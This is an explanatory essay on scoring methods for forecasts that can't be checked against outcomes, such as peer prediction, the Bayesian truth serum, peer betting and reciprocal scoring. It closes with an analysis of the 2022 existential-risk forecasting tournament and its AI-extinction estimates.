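The experiment provides little evidence about this danger. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams gave nobody an outside reason to distort the price and left manipulation for future work. Their traders could have tried to profit by pushing a self-resolving price and holding it there. Prices were equally volatile in both kinds of market (average standard deviation 0.17), so the traders probably didn't try this often. However, they had only ten short rounds to discover the tactic and could win only small sums with it.

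The hidden closing time mainly protects against a bet in the final second. It protects much less against someone with enough money to hold the price at 90% all week, such as a company whose product is under discussion. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams note that ordinary markets have resisted manipulation well in several studies, but concede that in a self-resolving market the slightest sign of manipulation might undo the convention of answering the question.

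To address remaining worries about manipulation, Abramowicz suggested restricting a market to a small group of trusted traders. In 2008, Graefe and Weinhardt took a related approach and settled long-term markets on the results of separate markets open only to experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams objected that an organiser must first decide who the experts are, when one of the main attractions of an open market is that it can reveal them.

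## Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum: scoring answers against other answers

A self-resolving market pays traders for anticipating one another, so they have little reason to act on evidence that others lack. *Peer prediction* is any method that scores a person's answer against other people's answers instead of the truth. It faces the same problem, but its better versions correct for it. Participants usually answer once, without seeing the others' answers. They report what their own evidence suggests instead of trading at a price.

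### Paying for agreement

The simplest version, *output agreement*, rewards people for matching another person's answer. Its best-known success is the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two strangers look at the same picture online and score points when they type the same word, which then becomes a label for the picture. Waggoner and Chen's *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* describes the paradox that such games seem to need none of the assumptions behind more elaborate methods, yet have worked very well in practice. They may work partly because a player who sees a dog can safely assume that her partner sees one too.

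That assumption fails for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and each person has private evidence, either alarming or calming, that is right 70% of the time. Someone with alarming evidence should put the chance of catastrophe at 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or 20.6%. For her, the chance that another person has alarming evidence is 0.206 × 0.7 + 0.794 × 0.3, or 38%. If a match pays $1, she expects 38 cents for reporting alarm and 62 cents for reporting calm. Everyone therefore reports calm, even if the catastrophe is coming and 70% of them have alarming evidence.

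With evidence of this kind, reporting alarm earns the higher expected score only if the person thinks the catastrophe more likely than not. If the prior chance is 10%, her evidence must be right more than 90% of the time, and hardly anyone has evidence that good about extinction. Asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no doesn't solve the problem, because people then hedge towards what everyone already believed, as Srinivasan and colleagues point out. Reciprocal scoring keeps this simple comparison but uses peers with strong forecasting records.

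### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, a paper that *Management Science* published the following year, found a way to repair the incentive. They were thinking of product reviews, grant panels and websites such as eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied. (Researchers have since applied peer prediction to language models as well.)

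In their method, each person reports only what her evidence suggests. The organiser works out what someone with that evidence should expect another person to report. In the catastrophe example, this forecast is a 38% chance that the other person will report alarm if she reports alarm, and 32% if she reports calm. The organiser then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the actual report of a *reference agent*, a participant whose answer stands in for the truth.

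Someone with alarming evidence believes the reference agent has a 38% chance of reporting alarm. If she reports alarm, the organiser scores her on that forecast, but if she reports calm, he scores her on a forecast of 32%, which she thinks is wrong. She therefore does best by reporting honestly, as long as the reference agent is honest too. She doesn't have to do the calculations herself, but she has to trust the organiser to do them correctly.

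The reward for honesty is small, however. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of −0.665 for reporting alarm and −0.674 for reporting calm, a difference of about 0.009. The reward is larger in an example from Miller and colleagues, in which half of all products are good, and a buyer has an 85% chance of liking a good product and a 45% chance of liking a bad one. A disappointed buyer expects −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one, a difference six or seven times as large.

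Multiplying every score by the same number increases the reward for effort without making dishonesty more attractive. In the catastrophe example, someone who does no research can always report calm, which is wrong only in the 34% of cases where research would have alarmed her. Research therefore raises her expected score by only 0.34 × 0.009, or about 0.003. For that gain to cover $10 worth of research, the organiser would have to multiply the scores by about 3,200, and a participant's payment could then vary by more than $2,400 depending on what one other person said.

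Most people would dislike that gamble, but the proof of honesty assumes they are indifferent to risk. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, or averaging each person's scores against many reference agents. Averaging removes the luck of being compared with an unusual peer, but participants still face uncertainty about whether the catastrophe is coming.

If people report publicly in turn, the last one has no later report to predict and so no reason to be honest. The person before her then has no reliable report to be scored against, and the problem spreads back to the first person. Miller and colleagues propose having the last three answer simultaneously and scoring them in a ring, each against the next.

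### Whose prior?

The organiser needs to know the prior chance of the event and the accuracy of people's evidence. A review site can estimate both from thousands of past ratings, but nobody has such a record for extinction. Participants must also agree with the organiser's estimates. If he uses a prior of 10% but a participant starts from 30%, she expects about 36% of people to report alarm even when her own evidence is calming. That is closer to the forecast he would derive from a report of alarm than to the one he would derive from a report of calm, so she expects a better score for reporting alarm.

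In this example, the method elicits honest reports only from people whose prior is between about 6% and 25%. Whatever their evidence, people with lower priors score best by reporting calm, and people with higher priors score best by reporting alarm. The median forecasts in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among worried participants, lie at or beyond those limits, so the method could fail for many people in both groups.

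Miller and colleagues propose letting people report their priors as well, preferably before they see any evidence. This would work for a reviewer about to try a new restaurant, but it is hard for someone who has spent ten years reading about AI risk and can't say what she would have believed without that reading.

A participant may also know something about her peers' opinions that the organiser doesn't. Miller and colleagues cite Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", employees who have one clue about whether a plan is good and another about whether the boss will like it. No scoring rule can make such an employee reveal only the first clue. Scoring her against a randomly chosen colleague would help only if her colleagues' opinions were hard to guess, and many specialists on extinction have published theirs, which makes them easier to guess.

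### The Bayesian truth serum

In a 2004 paper in *Science*, Drazen Prelec of MIT showed that the organiser doesn't need to know the prior if respondents answer a second question. His *Bayesian truth serum* asks each person for her own answer and for the percentage of people who will give each possible answer. A person who gives answer k receives

ln(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(q_j / x_j).

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and q_j is her own prediction for answer j. The second term is a logarithmic score for her predictions, with a maximum of zero when they are exactly right. The positive number α sets the weight of this term.

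The first term rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. If everyone predicts that 10% will report alarm and 20% do, those who report it each score ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, although they are a small minority. The others each score ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12.

This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the catastrophe example, people with alarming evidence expect 38% to report alarm and people with calming evidence expect 32%, so the average prediction will be somewhere in between. An alarmed person therefore expects alarm to be more common than the average prediction, and a calm person expects calm to be more common than the average prediction. If a large crowd answers honestly, the results are as follows.

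| | Share reporting alarm | Average prediction of that share | First term for "alarm" | First term for "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe coming | 70% | 36% | 0.66 | −0.75 |
| No catastrophe | 30% | 34% | −0.11 | 0.06 |

An alarmed person, who gives the catastrophe a 20.6% chance, expects a score of 0.05 for reporting alarm and −0.11 for reporting calm. Her gain from honesty, about 0.16, is roughly 17 times what it is when the organiser compares her with one reference agent. It is larger because the answers of a large crowd show almost conclusively whether the catastrophe is coming, while a single peer's answer contains little information about it.

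The surprisingly common answer can also be right when the majority is wrong. Suppose that 40% of people would be alarmed if a catastrophe were coming and 10% if it weren't. Most people report calm either way, but their predictions of the alarmed share all fall between 10% and 40%. Alarm is therefore more common than predicted only if the catastrophe is coming. Gao, Mao and colleagues note in *Trick or Treat* that Prelec and Seung used the serum in 2006 to recover correct answers that most people had missed.

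All this requires many respondents. In a small group, the share giving each answer varies a lot by chance, and one person's answer can noticeably change it. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later designed a version for small groups.

The serum also requires respondents to share a prior, though the organiser doesn't have to know it. A sceptic who started at 0.1% would expect about 30% of people to report alarm, whatever her own evidence was. If she knows that other people start from 10% and will predict about 34%, she will expect calm to be more common than predicted and will report it, so her answer will reveal her prior and not her evidence.

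*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes choice-matching, a method related to the serum in which part of a person's reward depends on the predictions of everyone who chose the same answer as she did. She has a reason to answer honestly if she expects people who share her opinion to predict best. The predictions can be about something checkable, so an organiser could group people by their views on extinction and score each group on its predictions of events due next year. But people would have no reason to join the group that shares their view unless they expected it to predict those events better.

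### When everyone gives the same answer

The arguments for honesty so far assume that other people are honest. If everyone in the catastrophe example ignores the evidence and reports calm, the method of Miller and colleagues gives each person a score of −0.38 per question. Anyone who reports alarm instead scores −0.48, so nobody gains by switching. This uninformative equilibrium gives higher scores than honesty, which averages −0.64. Everyone always reporting alarm is also an equilibrium, but each person scores only −0.96.

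Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, observe that in peer prediction the honest equilibrium typically does not have the highest expected payoff. To discourage collusion, Miller and colleagues propose choosing reference agents at random after the reports are in and having an outside expert check suspicious results. No expert could provide that check for forecasts of extinction. Miller and colleagues also propose having participants fund one another's rewards, which stops them from all gaining by colluding, but also from all gaining by being honest. The truth serum has the same property when α is 1, because the scores then add up to zero.

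Even the honest equilibrium may depend on modelling evidence as either alarming or calming, with no degrees in between. In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) consider people whose evidence comes in degrees but who must give one of two answers, and find that most of the equilibria known from the simpler model disappear. People whose evidence is barely alarming have almost the same beliefs as people whose evidence is barely calming, so both will give whichever answer pays slightly better.

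If the organiser has many similar questions, he can make unanimous answers unprofitable. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced a design for this in 2013. Two people earn $1 if their answers to the same question match, and lose $1 if one person's answer to that question matches the other's answer to a different one. People who always report calm match in both cases and earn nothing. In the catastrophe example, honest people agree 58% of the time on the same question and 55% on different ones, so they earn about 3 cents per comparison. Someone with alarming evidence now expects to gain 4 cents by reporting it and to lose 4 cents by reporting calm.

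This protects against people who always give the same answer, but not against a more elaborate agreement. If everyone reports alarm whenever a question has an odd number of letters, their answers match every time on the same question and about half the time on different ones, so they earn 50 cents per comparison, far more than honest people do. An organiser might also find hundreds of pictures to label or essays to grade, but there aren't hundreds of extinction risks about which people have equally good evidence.

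### Peker's bet on other people's answers

Cem Peker designed a method that needs only one question and is simple enough to explain to survey respondents. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* describes a version that uses an asset whose value is the share of people who answer "yes". The organiser sets its price at the share that people expect beforehand. Anyone who answers "yes" buys one unit, and anyone who answers "no" sells one. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) calls the same method peer betting.

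In the catastrophe example, 34% of people should report alarm on average. If each percentage point is worth a dollar, the asset's price is $34. Someone with alarming evidence expects the asset to be worth $38.24, so she gains $4.24 on average by reporting alarm, which amounts to buying it. Someone with calming evidence expects it to be worth $31.82 and gains $2.18 on average by selling. Each person receives the share of people who agreed with her minus the share expected to agree on average. The many-question design uses the same subtraction but estimates the expected share from the other questions.

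The organiser and the participants have to agree only on the expected share, not on all the beliefs behind it. That is still a demanding requirement for a question about extinction, because at a price of $34, only people whose prior is between about 5% and 21% would answer according to their evidence. An organiser who repeated the survey every year could use the previous year's result as the price, and Baillon and colleagues recommend something similar. But if every newspaper had since reported frightening news, everybody would expect the share to rise and would buy.

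To prevent people from coordinating on one answer, the organiser cancels all bets if the answers are unanimous. A group could get round this by having one volunteer answer differently. If 99 people out of 100 report calm and one reports alarm, the asset is worth $1. Each of the 99 gains $33 and the volunteer loses $33, which the others could refund. The volunteer has no reason to do this without a refund, so the rule works reasonably well among strangers who can't pay one another.

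Baillon and colleagues tested peer betting in two online experiments. In the first, participants could do a tedious task to obtain a piece of evidence or just guess. The researchers knew the truth, so they could pay for accuracy, which raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting raised it by nearly two-thirds as much without using the truth.

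The second experiment was a health survey during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents reported, for example, whether they had stood less than six feet from someone else in a queue the day before, and the betting price was the previous week's rate of rule-breaking. More people admitted to breaking the rules under peer betting than when they were paid a flat fee. The researchers ruled out the mere mention of the previous rate as the cause. They could not check whether the extra admissions were true, but people had little reason to invent them.

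### Candy, clowns and coordination

The evidence for the truth serum also comes mostly from surveys. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices, and more of them admitted it when the serum determined their reward. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested the serum on a larger scale in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), which Karger and colleagues cite as evidence that the serum makes people more honest in online surveys.

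But according to Baillon and colleagues, the organisers of the 2012 and 2017 studies did not explain the scoring to participants, telling them only that it rewarded honesty and came from a paper in *Science*. People may therefore have responded to the claim that honesty was rewarded rather than to the formula, in which case any impressive-sounding method might have worked as well.

Gao and colleagues instead showed people the exact payments. In their experiment, published in 2014, online workers played children who had gone trick-or-treating at a house of unknown type. Houses gave out M&M's and gummy bears, with 20% M&M's in one type of house and 70% in the other. Each child secretly received a random candy. A clown then asked what it was and paid the child according to what the other children claimed. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They saw a summary of one another's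 claims but couldn't talk.

The researchers tried four payment rules, with just over 100 games for each. All four made honesty an equilibrium.

| Payment rule | Games that settled on uninformative claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | about 46%, on M&M's | 5% |
| Agreeing on either candy pays the same | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | under 5% | none |
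| Unanimous claims pay 15 cents, honesty 50 cents | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, players earned $1.50 a round if they all claimed to have M&M's, but an average of 91 cents if they were honest. Under the second, many groups chose gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some players said afterwards that they had chosen them for that reason. The last two rules prevented most of this coordination, but players did not become honest. More than half of the players under the third rule seemed to answer almost at random.

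A fifth group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where people lose nothing by being honest. Seeing a payment table can prompt people to look for a strategy they would not otherwise have considered.

The design made coordination easy, though. The same people played together many times, saw what the others claimed, and knew from the instructions that misreporting was acceptable. Someone who answers a single survey about extinction has no such chance to learn what her peers will do. Identifying the candy also took no effort. In the first experiment by Baillon and colleagues, by contrast, people had to work for their evidence, and peer payments did better than a flat fee.

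The traders in Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams's self-resolving urn markets behaved more honestly than the participants in the trick-or-treat experiment, perhaps because no table showed them that agreeing on a particular answer would pay best.

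## Reciprocal scoring and the 2022 tournament on existential risk

Unlike most peer prediction methods, which have to work with whoever takes part, *reciprocal scoring* starts with people who have forecast well in the past. The organiser divides them into two teams that can't talk to each other, and pays each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. Karger and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who had run the tournaments that first identified superforecasters, proposed the method in 2021 for questions that nobody can settle in time, or ever. They think it could even apply to arguments about how history would have gone if leaders had made different choices.

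Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, so they don't have to wait for the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives the example of teams that make 25-year forecasts of engineered pandemics and learn within days how well they predicted each other. A forecaster can collect her money even if humanity later goes extinct, so the payout gives her no reason to understate that risk. But the method works only if the forecasts she is predicting are a good guide to the truth and she expects them to be honest.

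### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues illustrate the main danger with a question about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie each submit a number without knowing the others' answers. An answer of 0 takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick internet search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three numbers match, each person wins a large prize. Otherwise, they win nothing.

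If all three submit 0, none gains by switching, because a different number would forfeit the prize. The same is true if they all submit 100 million or all submit 500 million, so the game has three equilibria. The two worse ones, 0 and 100 million, take less work. The organiser can't reject lazy answers, because she doesn't know that careful work leads to 500 million.

The researchers rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work. Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does, though they needn't know who. They also believe that everyone who does the work will reach the same number, a belief that relies on a common prior. They can then win only by submitting 500 million, so they do the work too if the prize is worth the effort. The researchers say this holds even with a million other forecasters.

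Anna has this influence only because the prize requires everyone to agree. In practice, the researchers propose to pay people by their distance from the other team's median, which one person can hardly move. If 11 of the 12 people on the other team submit 100 million and one submits 500 million, the median is 100 million, so a forecaster who expects this should also submit 100 million. Under this rule, forecasters have to expect most of the other team to do the work. Most people who have spent years forecasting for fun may do it, but this is a much stronger assumption than that Anna alone will.

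The paper also has a more general model, in which forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about matching the others. They can pay for more precise evidence, and they buy more when the prize is larger. Everyone reports honestly, but the model assumes that forecasters consider every possible answer equally likely before doing any research, so there is no well-known estimate for them to lean towards.

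If a question has a well-known estimate, forecasters who care mainly about matching the others give their own evidence too little weight, which is the bias that Allen, Morris and Shin described. Questions about extinction from AI have several such estimates, including the 5% median from surveys of AI researchers.

### Four ways to game the scores

Karger and colleagues admit that their method is not "knave-proof" and discuss four problems. One is that a forecaster may think her peers are biased. If she expects them to be too optimistic about pandemics, she does best to report a number lower than the one she believes. The researchers' remedy is to recruit people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. This is more convincing for questions similar to those the forecasters built their records on than for questions about extinction.

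A forecaster may also have information that the other team lacks, such as an article in a language that few people read. To score well, she should ignore it if she thinks the other team will miss it. The researchers propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With a team of 12, the size the researchers used in their own tournament, it is 28%. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. The researchers note that Waggoner and Chen had already shown that people who earn more when their answers are closer to each other report what everyone knows that everyone else knows.

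Laziness is harder to detect. The researchers suggest recruiting people who value their reputation among teammates, requiring regular contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges award prizes for the most creative, logical and factually accurate explanations. Someone who had only guessed the other team's answer would have little to show the judges.

Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance. An organiser can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous, monitoring how people reason, using more than two teams, or comparing a forecaster with randomly chosen members of other teams.

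### A test with known answers

In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would be known within a month. They recruited 1,479 people through the survey website Prolific and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including vaccinations in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They gave five numbers for each quantity. They thought the true value had a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

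The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of about 430. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the five whose forecasts were closest to the average forecasts of a panel of superforecasters won $100 each. In the control group, five people won $100 each in a lottery. Seventeen superforecasters took the same survey and competed for prizes based on the real outcomes.

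The main measure of error was the squared difference between a person's middle number and the outcome, rescaled so that the ten questions could be averaged. A score of 0 matches the control group's mean error, one unit is that group's standard deviation, and lower scores are better. The control group's median is below 0 because a few very bad forecasters raised its mean.

| Group | Median error, middle number | Median error, all five numbers | Median time spent |
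|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, the reciprocal group was more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001) and statistically indistinguishable from the Brier group (p = 0.40). This doesn't prove the two methods work equally well. If one compares mean errors instead of medians, the Brier group's error was 0.18 lower than the control group's, while the reciprocal group's was 0.12 lower than the control group's.

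On the measure that uses all five numbers, the reciprocal group did significantly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). But this measure adds up the squared gaps between the outcome and each of the five numbers, so it favours people who give narrow ranges. In the paper's example, someone forecasts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and the temperature is 75. Her penalty is 1,125 points, while someone who gave five numbers very close to 80 would get about 125. The typical range in the reciprocal group was wider than in the Brier group on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two. The reciprocal group's worse score may therefore mean only that its members expressed more uncertainty.

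The choice of panel is a more serious limitation. The panel was probably the 17 superforecasters in the survey. If so, participants were predicting the answers of people who had their own reason to be right, so they did not face the circular problem of Anna, Bob and Charlie, in which everyone's best answer depends on everyone else's. There was still some circularity, because participants read in the instructions that each superforecaster would earn more for matching the others.

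The instructions also said that, because superforecasters are very accurate, the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Anyone who followed this advice would have behaved like a member of the Brier group. The researchers also gave everyone a link to historical data on each question, which left little room for private knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that people will make an effort to match a panel they trust, but much weaker evidence about whether two panels that score each other would stay honest when the outcome will never be known.

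### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

The researchers had already tried this in the summer of 2020. They recruited two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records and asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then asked how many would die in 2020 if the government immediately imposed one of 11 policies or one of two packages of policies. Without the word "immediately", forecasters might have read a mask mandate as a sign that the epidemic was getting worse.

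The tournament lasted two weeks. Forecasters worked alone for the first four days and could then read their teammates' arguments and see their team's median forecasts. They earned more the closer their own forecasts were to the other team's medians.

The forecasters expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks for everyone and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths in 2020, with a median estimate of 48,000. Their estimates for the three measures taken separately added up to 64,750, so they evidently thought the effects overlapped. They expected the stay-at-home order to be the most effective single policy, preventing 27,500 deaths, followed by a ban on gatherings of more than ten people. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent no deaths.

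The two teams ranked the policies in similar orders. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for deaths in 2021, though the researchers asked about only five of the policies for 2021. Some of this agreement follows from logic, since a package should prevent at least as many deaths as any of its parts. But this applies to only 7 of the 78 possible pairs of policies, so most of the agreement reflects judgment.

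The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. The paper describes the actual number as close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, but its appendix puts that percentile at 333,000 and the 95th at 450,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths and gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters might still have ranked the policies correctly, because whatever made them underestimate deaths may have affected their forecasts for every policy about equally.

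### What two teams can agree on

Karger and colleagues take the correlation between the teams' forecasts as a sign that reciprocal scoring can produce stable estimates of policies' relative effects. The correlation does show that the forecasters weren't answering at random. But the teams never answered the same question for a flat fee, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed as closely without the scoring. They also used the same kinds of sources, including published epidemiological models and news stories, and would have shared any mistakes in those sources.

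A simple model shows how little agreement can say about accuracy. Suppose each team's estimates are the sum of the true effects, an error that both teams make and an error of the team's own, with the three unrelated to one another. If their variances are T, C and N, the correlation between the teams is

(T + C) / (T + C + N).

A correlation of 0.83 between the teams' estimates means that errors specific to each team make up about a sixth of the variation. The rest could come from the true effects, from errors the teams share, or from both, and the teams would agree equally well in each case. Each team's estimates would have a correlation of 0.91 with the true effects if the rest came entirely from those effects, and zero if it came entirely from shared error.

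Later research on similar policies provides a partial check on the forecasts. The researchers cite a study of European regions that found restrictions on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures, and their forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, the forecasters' favourite single policy. The researchers reply that the order they described was stricter than most of those American states imposed. This is reasonable, but it also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong.

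After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven (37%) said they had sometimes reported something else. Those seven could each give more than one reason.

| Reason for reporting something else | Forecasters who gave it |
|---|---|
| My team's median is a good guide to the other team's, even if it is wrong | 7 |
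| I noticed patterns in how forecasters respond to these questions | 5 |
| The other team may be biased in a certain direction | 4 |
| I may know something that the other team doesn't | 3 |

All seven used their own team's median as a guide. The researchers' platform made this easy by displaying the median, but their list of four problems doesn't include the strategy. If many people do this, a team's early mistake can survive even after most members have privately rejected it. The seven said their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. The researchers call this minimal, but 15% of the forecast for 2020 is 42,000 deaths, more than the expected effect of any single policy. A forecaster who shifts all her answers by the same proportion distorts the comparison between policies less, but nobody checked whether the seven did so.

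### 169 people and the end of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources, and had four months to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar, in a post with the Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants, but Bridget Williams, in another, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's count must be right, because Hadshar's own table includes forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

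For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Of these two answers, the organisers rewarded only the predictions about other people's forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written arguments, and Astral Codex Ten notes that most of the prize money was unrelated to forecasting extinction itself.

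In the COVID-19 tournament, a forecaster who disagreed with the other team had to choose between honesty and money, because she could submit only one number. In the 2022 tournament, someone who thought that AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction could enter 10% as her own forecast and still earn a reward by predicting that the superforecasters would say 0.4%. She had no financial reason to misreport her belief, or to make it more accurate unless the same research would help her predict other people's forecasts.

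Hadshar describes the results as the first public forecasts of extinction from AI for which superforecasters had an incentive to be accurate. That is generous for the years after 2030, since the incentive applied to their predictions of one another's forecasts. For those years, the tournament paid people to study the question and one another's opinions of it, then asked for their own forecasts without rewarding accuracy.

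The superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, while the 29 AI experts who answered gave a median of 3%. The gap was proportionally smaller for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, with medians of 2.13% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. Both groups considered extinction from AI by 2030 very unlikely, with medians of 0.0001% for the superforecasters and 0.02% for the experts.

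Four months of argument hardly moved either side. The teams in the COVID-19 tournament had agreed closely without communicating, but they consisted of the same kind of people. If the Institute had made two panels of superforecasters predict each other's forecasts of extinction, they might well have converged on about 0.4%, and two panels of AI experts might have converged on about 3%. Each pair would have looked consistent. The choice of panel can therefore change the answer to such a question by a factor of about eight, and reciprocal scoring does not help the organiser choose.

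Karger and colleagues mention one way to handle such a split, which Scoblic and others proposed in 2021 for forecasts about China. Forecasters predict the answers of four schools of thought, on the theory that each school understands part of the truth. The researchers expect this to make mistakes easier to trace, but it does not settle how much weight each school should get.

### People who predict others well

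The superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than the experts. Within both groups, people with better scores tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar compares the median forecasts of all participants with those of the best-scoring fifth of each group.

| Forecast for 2100 | All super-forecasters | Best-scoring fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Best-scoring fifth (5 people) |
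|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are better at predicting others are also better at predicting the world, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. Hadshar reports some evidence of such a link for short-range forecasts but says it is unclear whether it holds for long-range ones. The post also mentions a simpler explanation for the superforecasters' advantage, which is that they belong to a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and about as well at predicting experts.

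People's tendency to assume that others think as they do could produce the same pattern. Suppose each person's guess at a group's median estimate of extinction risk is the geometric mean of her own estimate and the group's actual median. The table below shows what a worried person and a sceptic would guess.

| Person's own estimate | Guess about superforecasters (real median 0.38%) | Guess about experts (real median 3%) |
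|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9%, too high by 1.6 points | 5.5%, too high by 2.5 points |
| 0.1% | 0.19%, too low by 0.2 points | 0.55%, too low by 2.5 points |

Both people misjudge the experts by the same number of percentage points, but the sceptic comes much closer to the superforecasters. If the scores depend on percentage points, the sceptic gets a better score without being more skilful. If they depend on ratios, the worried person predicts the experts better, and the two end up about even overall. So the link between good scores and low estimates could be partly an effect of the scale the organisers used to measure errors.

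There is some evidence that people projected their views onto others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants who believed strongly in the danger of AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. They also find that these participants' own forecasts were particularly extreme for the long range but not for the short range. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. That is plausible, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would produce the same pattern.

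In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues urged people to treat such scores warily and to trust them only if they reduced noise, reduced bias or helped predict things that can be checked. Agreement between similar panels shows, at best, that the scores reduce noise. For extinction, the most important condition is that they help predict things that can be checked, and the tournament's short-range questions made it possible to start looking at the evidence for this.

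### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

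However, individual participants did not beat two very simple methods. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to do slightly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend.

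The experts' advantage was clearest on AI. Four questions were about three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
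| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid progress in AI was behind all four, so they aren't independent, and the evidence for the experts is much weaker than the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give.

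The experts' higher expectations also made them less accurate than the superforecasters on some questions. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Someone who generally expects technology to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions and badly on these, without any special insight into either subject.

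Even if the experts' forecasts of AI progress prove clearly more accurate than the superforecasters', that would not settle the disagreement about extinction. Hadshar reports that a survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters remained far below the experts, because the two groups also disagree about what such AI would do.

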